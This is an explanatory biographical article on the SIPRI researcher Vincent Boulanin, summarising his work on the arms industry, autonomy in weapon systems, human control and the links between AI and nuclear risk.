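# Vincent Boulanin: from a political science doctorate to head of SIPRI's AI governance work

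## Doctoral research in Paris on the arms industry, to 2014

Vincent Boulanin is a French political scientist who studies how states develop, use and control military technology. He is a senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and directs its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, according to his staff page, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*. He trained in the study of the arms industry, but much of his writing concerns autonomous weapons, including a 2017 report on autonomy in weapon systems.

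### SIPRI and the debate on autonomous weapons

SIPRI is an independent research institute that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. The Swedish government took the first steps towards founding it in 1964, and it opened in 1966. Its staff maintain databases on arms transfers, military spending and the world's largest arms producers, and publish a yearbook that draws on them. SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2014* (2015) shows that external grants supplied more than half of that year's turnover of about 54 million Swedish kronor. The Swedish government also provided a core grant that was not tied to any project. The institute has no official powers, so its influence depends on whether diplomats, officials and reporters trust its figures.

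An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States still dispute the definition, partly because a broad one would include equipment that navies have used for decades, such as shipboard guns that automatically detect and fire at incoming missiles.

The main forum for this dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and since November 2017 in a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. They are trying to settle whether existing law is enough or they need new rules, possibly in a new protocol. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

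Existing law here means international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to a war may fight. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and may target only fighters and military objectives. Even against a lawful target, they must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution also requires them to check, as far as feasible, what the target is, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These rules require judgement about the particular situation, and much of the debate over autonomous weapons is about who exercises that judgement, and when, if a machine picks the target.

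### The thesis and the deals behind it

Boulanin took his doctorate in political science at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS) in Paris. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist* page on him, he received it in October 2014 for a dissertation on how the European arms industry diversified into security. Neither that page nor SIPRI's gives the dissertation's exact title, supervisor or jury. In a 2012 paper, Boulanin wrote that he wanted to know how European states' changing sense of threat, and their reordering of external and internal security, affected the defence industry and were reflected in it.

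Boulanin's *Major arms industry acquisitions, 2010*, published in the SIPRI Yearbook for 2011, surveyed the company takeovers of 2010. Three deals exceeded $1 billion, after none had in 2009, but only the British firm Babcock's $2 billion purchase of VT Group further concentrated the largest American and West European producers. In the other deals, big firms were buying smaller ones, a significant number of which sold cybersecurity or intelligence services. Boeing paid $775 million for Argon ST, which worked in both markets, and the French group Safran bought L-1 Identity Solutions, an American biometrics company. Boulanin suggested that the arms industry was possibly restructuring by moving beyond its traditional market.

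### Which security industry?

In *Defence and security industry*, Boulanin (2012) doubted that there was a single security industry for arms makers to enter, although the obvious reading of these deals is that they were entering one. IRSEM, the French defence ministry's strategic research institute, published the paper, which is subtitled "Which security industry are you speaking about?"

Boulanin argues that the defence industry may be hard to measure but is fairly easy to recognise, because it has essentially one customer, the state, and makes things for military use. The security industry lacks these distinguishing features. Its customers may be police forces, airports, companies or householders, and public officers or private guards may use its equipment to guard a border or a head office. He concludes that nobody can define the security industry without first defining security.

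For that he turns from economics to international relations theory, in particular to the Copenhagen School, the scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver who helped to reopen the concept of security after the Cold War. He takes four questions from them: what the nature of the insecurity is, what needs securing (the "referent object"), who is in charge of securing it, and by what means. During the Cold War the standard answers were a foreign army, the state, the armed forces and military power. A health ministry might answer, just as correctly, with a pandemic, the population, public health agencies and medicine. Because the answers vary so much from one scholar or official to the next, even on national security alone, Boulanin treats the concept as having no fixed content.

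Buzan responded by widening the concept of security to include environmental, economic and societal dangers as well as military ones. Others deepened it by considering the security of individuals, regions or the whole world as well as that of the state. Boulanin stays out of this debate because choosing a list of threats describes a particular security policy and does not change the concept itself.

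He leans more on Wæver's theory of securitization, which holds that an issue becomes a security issue when people successfully present it as one. Boulanin summarizes this in five steps. Someone names a thing that must be protected and describes a danger to it as existential. One or more agents with the authority to do so advance the claim, exceptional measures follow, and a community, or part of one, accepts them. If it doesn't, the issue stays in ordinary politics.

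Boulanin concludes from this that researchers should not write that terrorism and organised crime are the gravest threats to the EU's population, only that the EU has identified them as such. This rule lets him treat arms companies as participants in the process. In his account, they supply what worried governments order, but they also promote their own idea of what security is and how to obtain it.

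Boulanin's definition of security starts from the one the political scientist Arnold Wolfers gave in 1952, which is the absence of threats to "acquired values" (whatever someone already holds and wants to keep) and the absence of fear that those values will be attacked. David Baldwin had amended this to a low probability of damage, because builders can limit the damage from an earthquake even though nobody can make one less likely. Boulanin keeps the acquired values and drops the probability. He argues that talk of probability suggests experts can measure risk from outside, whereas he follows sociologists who hold that nothing is a risk until someone analyses it as one. He therefore defines security as an agent's assurance that the values it has made its own will not be jeopardised. This is contestable, because although how people count earthquake losses depends on what they value, a badly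 built house falls down whatever its owner believes, a fact that Baldwin's definition accommodates more easily.

The security industry is then the sum of economic activities that raise such assurance, a definition that Boulanin notes would include the pharmaceutical industry. Carlos Martí Sempere had used a narrower definition in a survey of the European security market, covering only goods against terrorism and organised crime. Boulanin asks how equipment that limits damage from a bomb could be separated from equipment that limits damage from a flood. He grants that a narrow definition may be best for estimating the market's monetary value, but that was not his aim, so he wrote of security industries in the plural. He suggests that the whole is like a nebula, with no clear edge, and like a rhizome, the centreless root system that Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used as an image of knowledge.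 A researcher who picks out one part to study should therefore acknowledge that the choice is their own.

Boulanin proposes five criteria for picking out the parts, then applies each to the arms industry.

| Criterion | What it separates | Where the arms industry falls |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Public bodies from private ones, and so security as a public good from security that only those who pay enjoy | The armed forces, providing a public good |
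| Referent and acquired value | Protection of the state, the individual, a border, the environment and so on | The state and its sovereignty, or "external security" |
| Threat | Dangers that people cause from those they do not | Mainly conventional attack by another state, increasingly terrorism and other asymmetric threats |
| Technology | Tracking, detection, biometrics, armour, communications | No single answer |
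| Security mechanism | Surveillance, prevention, protection, crisis management, recovery | No single answer for the industry as a whole |

The arms industry differs from related industries mainly in that soldiers use its products, so the first sign of diversification would be sales to other users.

Boulanin's main example is Lockheed Martin, then the world's largest arms producer. Under the heading "homeland security", the company advertised biometrics, detection systems, command-and-control systems, chemical and biological sensors, drones and emergency response systems. Boulanin found that the command-and-control systems descended directly from military work, while the biometrics came from the civilian commercial sector. The heading covered both old military products with new labels and lines of business that owed little to the military, and telling them apart required checking each product.

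The same criteria can be applied to Safran's purchase of L-1. By buying a biometrics firm, an arms maker gains a product whose end user may be a police force or a border agency. The value being protected shifts from territorial integrity towards internal order, and the threat changes from an armoured division to a person with a false identity. The customer may still be the state, and the security may still be a public good. Safran's position has therefore changed on some criteria but not on others, and saying only that it "entered the security market" would obscure this.

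Boulanin concedes several of the paper's limits. The categories overlap, and none yields a group of firms that an economist could measure. He offers a way of looking at diversification but does not establish how far it had gone, and he names case studies of a handful of large producers as the natural next step. He is less convincing when he justifies treating security and defence differently. He rejects any definition of security fixed in advance, yet he defines defence as production for the military, following SIPRI's method for ranking the hundred largest producers, because he finds no serious disagreement about what defence covers. His own remarks on the French gendarmerie and the Italian carabinieri, military forces that do police work at home, suggest that the boundary of defence is less settled than that.

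### Borders and cyberspace

Boulanin and the defence economist Renaud Bellais presented a paper in Montreal in May 2011 on how the EU manages its external border. In the title, they ask whether Europe was heading towards a high-tech "limes", the Latin word for the Roman Empire's fortified frontier. The paper became a chapter in a 2014 volume on border walls and fences edited by Élisabeth Vallet. Boulanin cites the Montreal version in his 2012 paper when he notes that drones already monitored the border between the United States and Canada and that the EU was considering them for the Mediterranean. In the terms of the 2012 paper, border security has its own acquired value (control over who and what crosses) and its own users, such as customs services, coastguards and the EU's border agency Frontex, but it could use existing military drones.

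Jackson and Boulanin's *Arms production and military services*, in the SIPRI Yearbook for 2013, covered an industry under pressure from budget cuts. Boulanin wrote the section on cybersecurity, his second case. He cited an estimate that public and private cybersecurity spending worldwide was about $60 billion in 2011, equal to 3.5 per cent of world military expenditure, with the United States accounting for half. His concern was political as much as commercial, because a state that relies on private firms for its cyberdefence may find it harder to oversee them or hold them to account.

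In an essay SIPRI published in May 2013, Boulanin turned from the arms industry to arms control. Russia had submitted a draft code of conduct for information security to the UN in 2011, and the debate that followed raised the idea of a treaty banning cyberweapons, like those banning chemical and biological arms. Boulanin thought such a ban unlikely because states did not agree on what a cyberweapon was, and any list would be out of date before they adopted it. Software costs almost nothing to copy and store, no government would let outsiders scan its networks, and attackers can hide who they are. Many states might also not want to give up a means of acting secretly and without armed force. He looked instead to restraint, through pledges not to strike first, a rule against attacking civilian infrastructure, and cyberweapons that delete themselves when hostilities end. He admitted that compliance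 would be very hard to verify, but thought the negotiations could still build some confidence. The CCW states have likewise yet to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons.

### When he joined SIPRI

Both SIPRI and the European Science-Media Hub give 2014 as the year Boulanin joined the institute, but he had been connected with it since at least 2011. The author's note to *Major arms industry acquisitions, 2010*, in the 2011 Yearbook, lists him as a visiting research fellow with SIPRI's Arms Production Programme and still a doctoral student at EHESS. The title page of the 2012 paper lists him as a research associate at SIPRI, and in May 2013 SIPRI (2013) introduced him as an "Associated Research Fellow".

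He also supplied data to SIPRI from outside the institute. Jackson's *The SIPRI Top 100 arms-producing companies, 2009* lists him as a member of the SIPRI Arms Industry Network, a group of contributors at institutions from Barcelona to Seoul, and gives his affiliation as EHESS. Jackson's update a year later, *The SIPRI Top 100 arms-producing and military services companies, 2010*, repeats the credit.

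The year 2014 probably marks his move from these visiting and associate positions to a staff post, although neither biography states this explicitly. SIPRI also places the doctorate before the move. He received the degree in October, so he would have started in the last three months of the year, unless SIPRI's dates are approximate.

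## Mapping autonomy in weapon systems, late 2014 to 2017

In November 2014, a month after receiving his doctorate, Boulanin was still writing about cybersecurity, now as it affected nuclear weapons and power plants. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Dangers*, Boulanin and Ogilvie-White (2014) judged it extremely unlikely that hackers could cause the launch of a nuclear weapon, because they would need detailed knowledge of one particular system. They thought it more feasible for hackers to steal weapon designs or warhead transport schedules, since more people handle that information on more computers. They also worried about power plants that were replacing analogue controls with digital ones. In 2003 a computer worm had reportedly paralysed two process control systems at a plant in Ohio for several hours, but did little harm because the plant's main controls were analogue.

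Boulanin pointed out in a 2013 essay that inspectors can count tanks and warheads but not malicious software. He later met a similar problem in autonomous weapons, whose autonomy lies mostly in their programming.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

By November 2015 Boulanin had turned to autonomous weapons and the legal checks states should make before using a new weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. His paper *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* examined how such a review would work for a weapon that performs some tasks by itself. Reviewers need to test its performance elaborately and estimate the risk that its users will lose control of it. Such tests are expensive, so he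 saw a strong incentive for states to share their methods and results.

In a SIPRI news item on the study, Boulanin said that fewer than 20 states were known to have a formal review procedure. Article 36 is a weak safeguard on its own, because most states have no known procedure and those that do judge their own weapons.

He returned to the subject in December 2017 with Maaike Verbruggen, a Dutch researcher who had joined SIPRI as a research assistant in April 2016. Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017) summarized a two-day SIPRI conference on cyberwarfare, AI and robotics, and the enhancement of soldiers' abilities. They concluded that reviewers face similar difficulties in all three fields, although some of the technology was mature and some still experimental. For a companion volume, they sent governments a questionnaire about who conducts their reviews, how they interpret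 the obligation and what methods they use. In April 2018 Boulanin moderated a SIPRI event at the UN in Geneva on reviews of autonomous weapons (Digital Watch, *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, 2018).

### How the mapping study worked

In March 2016, Boulanin reviewed the diplomatic talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*. According to SIPRI's summary, most states were still trying to understand the issues, and the EU had no clear position because its members did not share one. By then, he was leading a project to supply some of the missing knowledge.

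SIPRI launched the project in February 2016. In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a primer published that December, Boulanin (2016) described the aim as a "reality check" for diplomats and the public. He planned four working papers, on the technology, the economics, the weapons' capabilities and the politics, and a final report in early 2017. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium lists two working papers from December 2016, the primer and a study of where the relevant innovation was happening. The final report came out in November 2017, the week the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts first met.

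Boulanin and Verbruggen describe *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) as a one-year study. It was funded by the foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. None of these four countries was among the nine that Boulanin had listed in the primer as clear supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons, though he and Verbruggen state that the views in the report are theirs alone. Boulanin had thanked Verbruggen in the primer for her work on the literature and the data. She became co-author of the final report, while SIPRI described Boulanin as its main author. In the month the report was published, she left SIPRI for doctoral research on military innovation in AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

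The authors reviewed the technical and military literature, interviewed experts and surveyed military research projects in China and the ten largest arms-producing countries. They also built a dataset of military systems with at least one autonomous function. By April 2017 it included 381 systems, deployed or under development, in 12 countries: China, France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, 175 carried weapons, 195 did not, and the status of 11 was unclear. The dataset includes unarmed systems partly because they could be armed later.

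The authors looked for at least three independent sources for each system, including company websites, trade guides, news reports and YouTube videos, and colour-coded the entries by reliability. Much of the material comes from manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do. The authors acknowledge the risk of bias and do not claim the dataset is complete.

### Three ways of defining autonomy

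Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. Following the defence analyst Paul Scharre, they distinguish three approaches to deciding when a machine counts as autonomous, a question on which experts disagree.

Many experts classify weapon systems by the role of the human. A system is semi-autonomous if a person must act at some stage ("in the loop"), supervised if a person watches and can step in ("on the loop"), and fully autonomous if nobody is in a position to intervene ("out of the loop"). Others classify systems by how sophisticated the machine's decisions are, and distinguish between automatic, automated and autonomous systems. The British government took this approach when it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent.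 The US definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself, so it includes automatic shipboard guns, which the British definition excludes. A treaty would therefore cover very different weapons depending on which definition it used.

The authors chose the functional approach, which classifies the tasks that a machine performs by itself. They thought it imprecise, and perhaps meaningless, to call a whole weapon autonomous, because a drone may steer itself while a person selects its targets, and this division of labour may change during a mission. Autonomous targeting also raises far more legal and moral objections than autonomous navigation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of international humanitarian law, had likewise based its definition of autonomous weapons on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

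Whatever the function, the machine senses, decides and acts. Sensors collect data, and software interprets it, often by comparing it with stored patterns. A control system then determines what to do, and motors, wings or weapons carry out the decision. Reactive systems follow fixed rules. A landmine, for example, explodes if the weight on it falls within a certain range. Deliberative systems compare the likely results of different actions with a goal. The European Meteor missile does this when it computes the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target that someone has already chosen. A deliberative system can handle situations that its designers did not foresee, but it still does only what they programmed it to do.

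The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, has autonomy in targeting but not in movement, since it goes where the ship goes. Its radar detects targets by sending out radio signals and picking up the reflections. To identify a threat, its control system checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun cannot engage objects outside a set speed range, which the crew can adjust. When several objects qualify, guns of this type generally engage the most imminent threat first. The Phalanx can then fire without a further order, although a commander decides when to switch it on and an operator can abort an attack.

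The guns thus rely on speed and path instead of actually recognising a missile. This is safer at sea than on land, where a mistake is more likely to hit civilians. The authors suggest that this is why the land-based version can engage only incoming projectiles in the air. They could not establish how crews actually use such guns, but they assume that supervised automatic fire is standard, because the guns are a last line of defence.

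### What the dataset showed

Movement was the most common use of autonomy, with 277 systems that could direct their own motion in some way. Targeting came next, with 154. In 50 of these, the software found and tracked targets but a person decided whether to fire. Another 24 were surveillance systems that passed on what they found. It was unclear whether 31 others could fire by themselves. The remaining 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, a total that matches the lists in the report's appendix.

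| Type | Systems | Purpose | Status in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | 19 | Shooting down missiles, rockets or aircraft | 18 complete, 1 in development |
| Active protection | 17 | Stopping missiles and rockets aimed at armoured vehicles | 7 in use |
| Loitering weapons | 9 | Circling over an area, then diving onto a target | 4 operational, 5 cancelled |
| Robotic sentry guns | 3 | Guarding borders and bases | 2 in use, 1 retired |
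| Combat drones | 1 | Attacking from the air | In development |

The figure of 49 therefore overstates what armies had in service. It also includes two sentry guns, one Israeli and one South Korean, that by the authors' own description could only alert an operator, who then decided whether to shoot.

Most of the 49 systems are defensive, and at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems. The main reason for letting them fire by themselves is speed. An active protection system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker launches it from at least 400 metres away. One that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres, and no person could approve the shot in that time.

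Target-recognition software dates from the 1970s and matches sensor data against a library of templates. It might identify a tank by its shape and height, or a submarine by its sound. The study found that the software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose quickly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Existing systems could not tell whether civilians were near a target, which they would need to do to follow the rule against excessive civilian harm. Sentry guns could detect people, mainly from heat and movement, but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

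Customers sometimes wanted less autonomy than manufacturers offered. The South Korean firm DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect, warn and shoot people by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the firm added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. According to DODAAM, every user had chosen that mode.

Loitering weapons were the exception to the defensive pattern. Operators of Israel's Harpy set its search area, flying time and type of target in advance. The Harpy then flies to the area, searches for radar signals and dives onto a radar it finds, without anyone approving the attack. It can search for two hours, and a later model for nine. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all started similar projects but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was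 controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

The authors conclude that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets autonomously, but they also describe a counterexample, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, which can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and attack them with no further human input. They left guided missiles out of the dataset because covering them would have required a separate study, so the conclusion holds only for the kinds of weapon they counted.

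### Machine learning and civilian firms

In machine learning, a program extracts statistical patterns from many examples, so engineers do not have to write every rule by hand. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) predicted that machine learning would improve target recognition, but found it in weapons only at the experimental stage. Armies lacked training data, and much of what existed was secret. Engineers also had trouble explaining what a system had learned, which made it hard to predict how it would respond to something new. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a lion so slightly that no person could see the difference, and the software labelled it a library. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment might also pick up behaviour that nobody intended. An Article 36 review would then have approved a weapon that no longer behaved as it did in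 the tests.

Some of these technical limits have since disappeared. The study reported that speech software could recognise words but could not follow a conversation, so soldiers could not brief a robot in ordinary language. Large language models can now follow a conversation. The legal difficulty remains, because understanding an order differs from judging whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

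In the survey of research and industry, Boulanin returned to the subject of his doctorate. Civilian companies such as Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Baidu and Toyota led innovation in autonomy and could spend far more on research than arms producers. Arms producers still mattered because military users usually had to adapt commercial products and many civilian firms had little interest in military contracts. The authors therefore advised states to direct any controls at the late stages of weapon development, where civilian and military products diverge, and to leave basic research alone. They also wanted states to stop terrorists and criminals from turning civilian products into weapons. These aims partly conflict, because most of the necessary components were already on sale and controls on them would affect civilian users too.

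### Human control or a ban

The authors' main advice to the CCW was to stop concentrating on "full autonomy" and study how autonomy changes human control. They argued that the search for a threshold had trapped diplomats in a dispute over definitions and did not match military plans, at least in the United States, where the Department of Defense described autonomy as a complement to human decisions. SIPRI quoted Boulanin as saying that autonomy would change how people interact with weapons but would "never completely replace them". He wanted diplomats to ask how autonomy alters people's decisions in war and what would keep human control adequate or meaningful.

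The authors used the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 to show that a person in the loop is not enough by itself. The combat system on the US warship *Vincennes* correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending fighter and shot it down. Control therefore also depends on training and on how clearly the machine presents information. They proposed that delegates work through concrete cases, such as a loitering weapon, and ask how the area, the flying time and the operator's role affect whether its use is lawful and acceptable. Boulanin pursued these questions in later studies of human control.

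The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 61 non-governmental organisations, wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. By October 2017, 19 states supported a ban. Opponents of these weapons doubted that it was morally acceptable to let machines decide whom to kill, and feared that the weapons would damage stability between states and make it easier to resort to force. Many legal scholars thought machines would probably never be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the value of a target depends on the circumstances and nobody has an objective measure of it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond human control, and 3,105 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by early 2017.

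Boulanin and Verbruggen neither endorsed nor rejected a ban. On the legal objection, they cited the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who argued that a commander could set a conservative limit on civilian harm before launch and restrict where and for how long the weapon operates. Boulanin and Verbruggen inferred that existing law confined autonomous attacks to a few situations, typically predetermined targets in places with little else around. They also doubted that anyone had shown that the public opposed these weapons. In an international survey of 1,002 people, 67 per cent wanted to ban all types, but an American study found that support for developing them rose if other countries were doing so.

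The case for dropping "full autonomy" is weaker than the case for studying human control. The authors wrote that no weapon would ever be fully autonomous, because people will always write its program and limit its freedom of action in some way. The campaign meant something narrower, a weapon that selects and fires on targets without human intervention, and by the authors' account the Harpy already did that. The Pentagon's 2017 comments about keeping people involved also gave no assurance about what later governments or other countries would do, which is the risk a pre-emptive ban is meant to guard against. The two sides were close on "meaningful human control", which the authors credited the campaign with helping to establish as a possible basis for regulation.

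States have still not settled the matter. SIPRI (2025) described them as weighing legally binding rules, political commitments and new governance frameworks, with the expert group's mandate due to expire at the end of 2026. Boulanin and Verbruggen had addressed their recommendations only to the CCW, but the diplomacy has since spread to the UN General Assembly, which scheduled informal consultations for May 2025. Before those consultations, *Code and Conflict*, a paper from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, urged states, including those with a military interest in autonomous weapons, to work towards strong international norms.

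## Nuclear risk and human control of weapons, 2018 to 2022

The CCW covers only conventional weapons, so the diplomats whom Boulanin and Verbruggen addressed in 2017 were not discussing nuclear ones. Boulanin thought that advances in AI mattered for nuclear weapons too, and from 2018 he studied whether AI could make nuclear war more likely. At the same time, he worked on what people must do in practice to keep control of an autonomous weapon, and who is responsible for unlawful harm if they fail.

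### A project in three regions

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded a two-year SIPRI project on AI and strategic stability. Boulanin used the analyst Pavel Podvig's definition of strategic stability as a situation in which countries are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. A deterrent depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to fire first in a crisis, or to keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes.

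SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019. Each led to a volume of essays titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the first volume, on the Euro-Atlantic region; Saalman (2019) edited the second, on East Asia; and Topychkanov (2020) edited the third, on South Asia. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), the final report, combined the findings in June 2020.

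Lora Saalman was the first US citizen to earn a doctorate from the international relations department of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and did all her coursework in Chinese. She is now an associate senior fellow at SIPRI. Petr Topychkanov, a Russian historian, joined SIPRI in 2018 after working at the Carnegie Moscow Center and at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. A conference volume from the Pakistani institute CISS (2025) lists him as head of an IMEMO section on South and Southeast Asia, and SIPRI lists him as an associate senior researcher. Fei Su, a Chinese researcher who still works at SIPRI, and Moa Peldán Carlsson, then a research assistant, also co-wrote the final report.

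The first two volumes differ in emphasis. The Euro-Atlantic contributors worried mainly that armed forces would overlook how brittle the technology was, since a system may fail badly on a task only slightly different from those in its training. Saalman found more enthusiasm in East Asia, where experts saw advantages in machines that apply objective criteria and react faster than people, particularly for a country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack. The same fear might lead a weak state to adopt the technology before testing it properly.

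### Where AI could enter nuclear forces

Automation in nuclear forces is much older than machine learning. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand. As Boulanin and colleagues describe it, the system checked whether someone had switched it on, whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and whether it had lost contact with the General Staff's war room. If all three were true, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

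Boulanin and his co-authors saw the most promise in early warning. Machine learning could help sensors recognise unusual movements of troops or weapons, find patterns in more intelligence data than analysts can read, and estimate whether a rival is preparing an attack. Drones could watch areas that are too dangerous or remote for crews. In principle, this gives commanders a clearer picture and more time.

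They expected much less change in command and control, the system through which leaders order a launch. It is already heavily automated, and a government that wanted to automate it further could use conventional rule-based programs. Machine learning was still too unpredictable for a system in which one error could start a war. Most nuclear experts agreed, although two Americans argued in August 2019 that the United States should have its own automated system. More modest uses were more likely, such as detecting cyberattacks or having drones relay orders when satellites fail.

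Machine learning could help nuclear delivery systems such as missiles and hypersonic vehicles navigate and resist jamming. Russia was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres that could carry a nuclear weapon. It has to be autonomous because nobody can steer a long-range craft remotely in deep water. Autonomy in flight is not new, since an ordinary ballistic missile also flies to its target without human help. Unlike missiles, drones can patrol for long periods and, if they still have a communications link, return without attacking.

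AI could also affect the nuclear balance through non-nuclear forces. Better target recognition would improve missile defences, and better software could help conventional weapons or cyberattacks disable an enemy's missiles before launch. A country that improves its defences can therefore look to its rival as if it is preparing a first strike. Forged video or audio might also deceive the people who give or carry out orders.

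### When belief is enough

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because they are so hard to find. Some scholars feared that large numbers of cheap underwater drones could find them, but naval experts were extremely sceptical because seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. Drones could more plausibly watch the narrow passages that submarines must use. That would still worry China, France, India and the United Kingdom, which have few such submarines.

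Boulanin and colleagues argue that a government's belief that its rival has such a capability could cause harm even if the system never worked. An autonomous drone looks the same from outside as a remotely controlled one, and a government that cannot measure its rival's progress may assume the worst. It might then rush its own AI into service, build more nuclear weapons, abandon a promise not to use them first, put them on higher alert or automate retaliation. Any of these steps could frighten the rival in turn.

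This is the project's strongest argument, because it does not depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Some of what states were already discussing also supported it. After the United States announced a programme in 2014 to keep its military lead through new technology, Russian strategists openly considered offsetting that lead with more nuclear weapons. The project's forecasts have aged less well. One was that the latest advances would take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes armed forces as already using AI for target recognition, including in some loitering weapons.

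### From a lost drone to a nuclear alert

The final report distinguishes three ways a crisis could become nuclear. Escalation is accidental if it results from something nobody planned, such as a false alarm. It is inadvertent if one side acts on purpose but does not realise that the other will see the action as crossing a line. It is deliberate if a government knowingly chooses to escalate, perhaps because it is losing a conventional war.

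One workshop participant devised a scenario of inadvertent escalation near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base. A US ally without nuclear weapons loses control of an underwater surveillance drone close to Russian waters and does not tell Washington. Russian seabed sensors then detect an unknown object, which could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert as a precaution. American early-warning systems detect the change, and the United States raises its own alert. Russia now sees an adversary preparing for war, and the United States cannot explain the object because it does not know whose it is.

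The paper calls this a remote possibility. AI plays a small part, since a remotely controlled drone that lost its link could cause the same confusion. The danger comes mainly from poor underwater sensors, an ally's silence and two arsenals already on alert. Unmanned craft may calm some confrontations. When China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016, it returned it within about a week and relations did not suffer much, which would hardly have been true if it had seized a submarine with a crew.

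The workshops also discussed what might happen today in a false alarm like the one in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a war with only five and reported a malfunction. Some participants feared that an officer might trust a more capable machine-learning system too much to overrule it. A Russian expert replied that such alarms happen all the time and that states cross-check them against other systems. Others doubted that a poor or frightened state would pay for so many extra systems.

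Participants were more sceptical that a government would launch a preventive attack because software predicted a nuclear attack. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so engineers have no real cases of preparation for a nuclear attack to train such software on. They would have to use war games, which reflect their designers' assumptions.

### The remedies

To prevent false alarms from leading to a launch, the authors advised states to keep early-warning systems separate from launch systems, with people as the only link between them. They also recommended using several kinds of sensor, and algorithms trained on different data, so that a single flaw would not affect them all. Operators would also need thorough training. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq even though people were supervising it.

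Many of the political remedies date from before the AI boom. Boulanin and his co-authors thought it would help if every nuclear-armed state promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Some participants disagreed, notably Russians and Americans, and the co-authors saw little chance that Russia or the United States would make such a promise. They also proposed lower alert levels, published policies on military AI and a named official in each country whom foreign governments could contact. A duty to announce undersea operations would directly address the Murmansk case.

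The most specific new proposal was to ban fully automated nuclear command and control, since every workshop participant was uncomfortable with that degree of automation. The ban would be hard to verify because inspectors would have to read the code of a launch system, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. The authors suggested that states could adopt it without verification, as they did with the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. This would set a clear standard but do little to reassure a government that already suspects its rival of cheating.

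Saalman and Su have continued this work. In October 2025, they and two colleagues reported in SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states generally supported human control over nuclear decisions but had not agreed on what it meant. In SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), Saalman and Su examined the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose results included a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

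### Three kinds of control

States in the CCW had gone further towards agreement on human control, but only in general terms. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed 11 guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles did not specify how much control that requires, or when. SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop on these questions in Stockholm in June 2019, where participants worked through realistic hypothetical cases on land, at sea and in the air.

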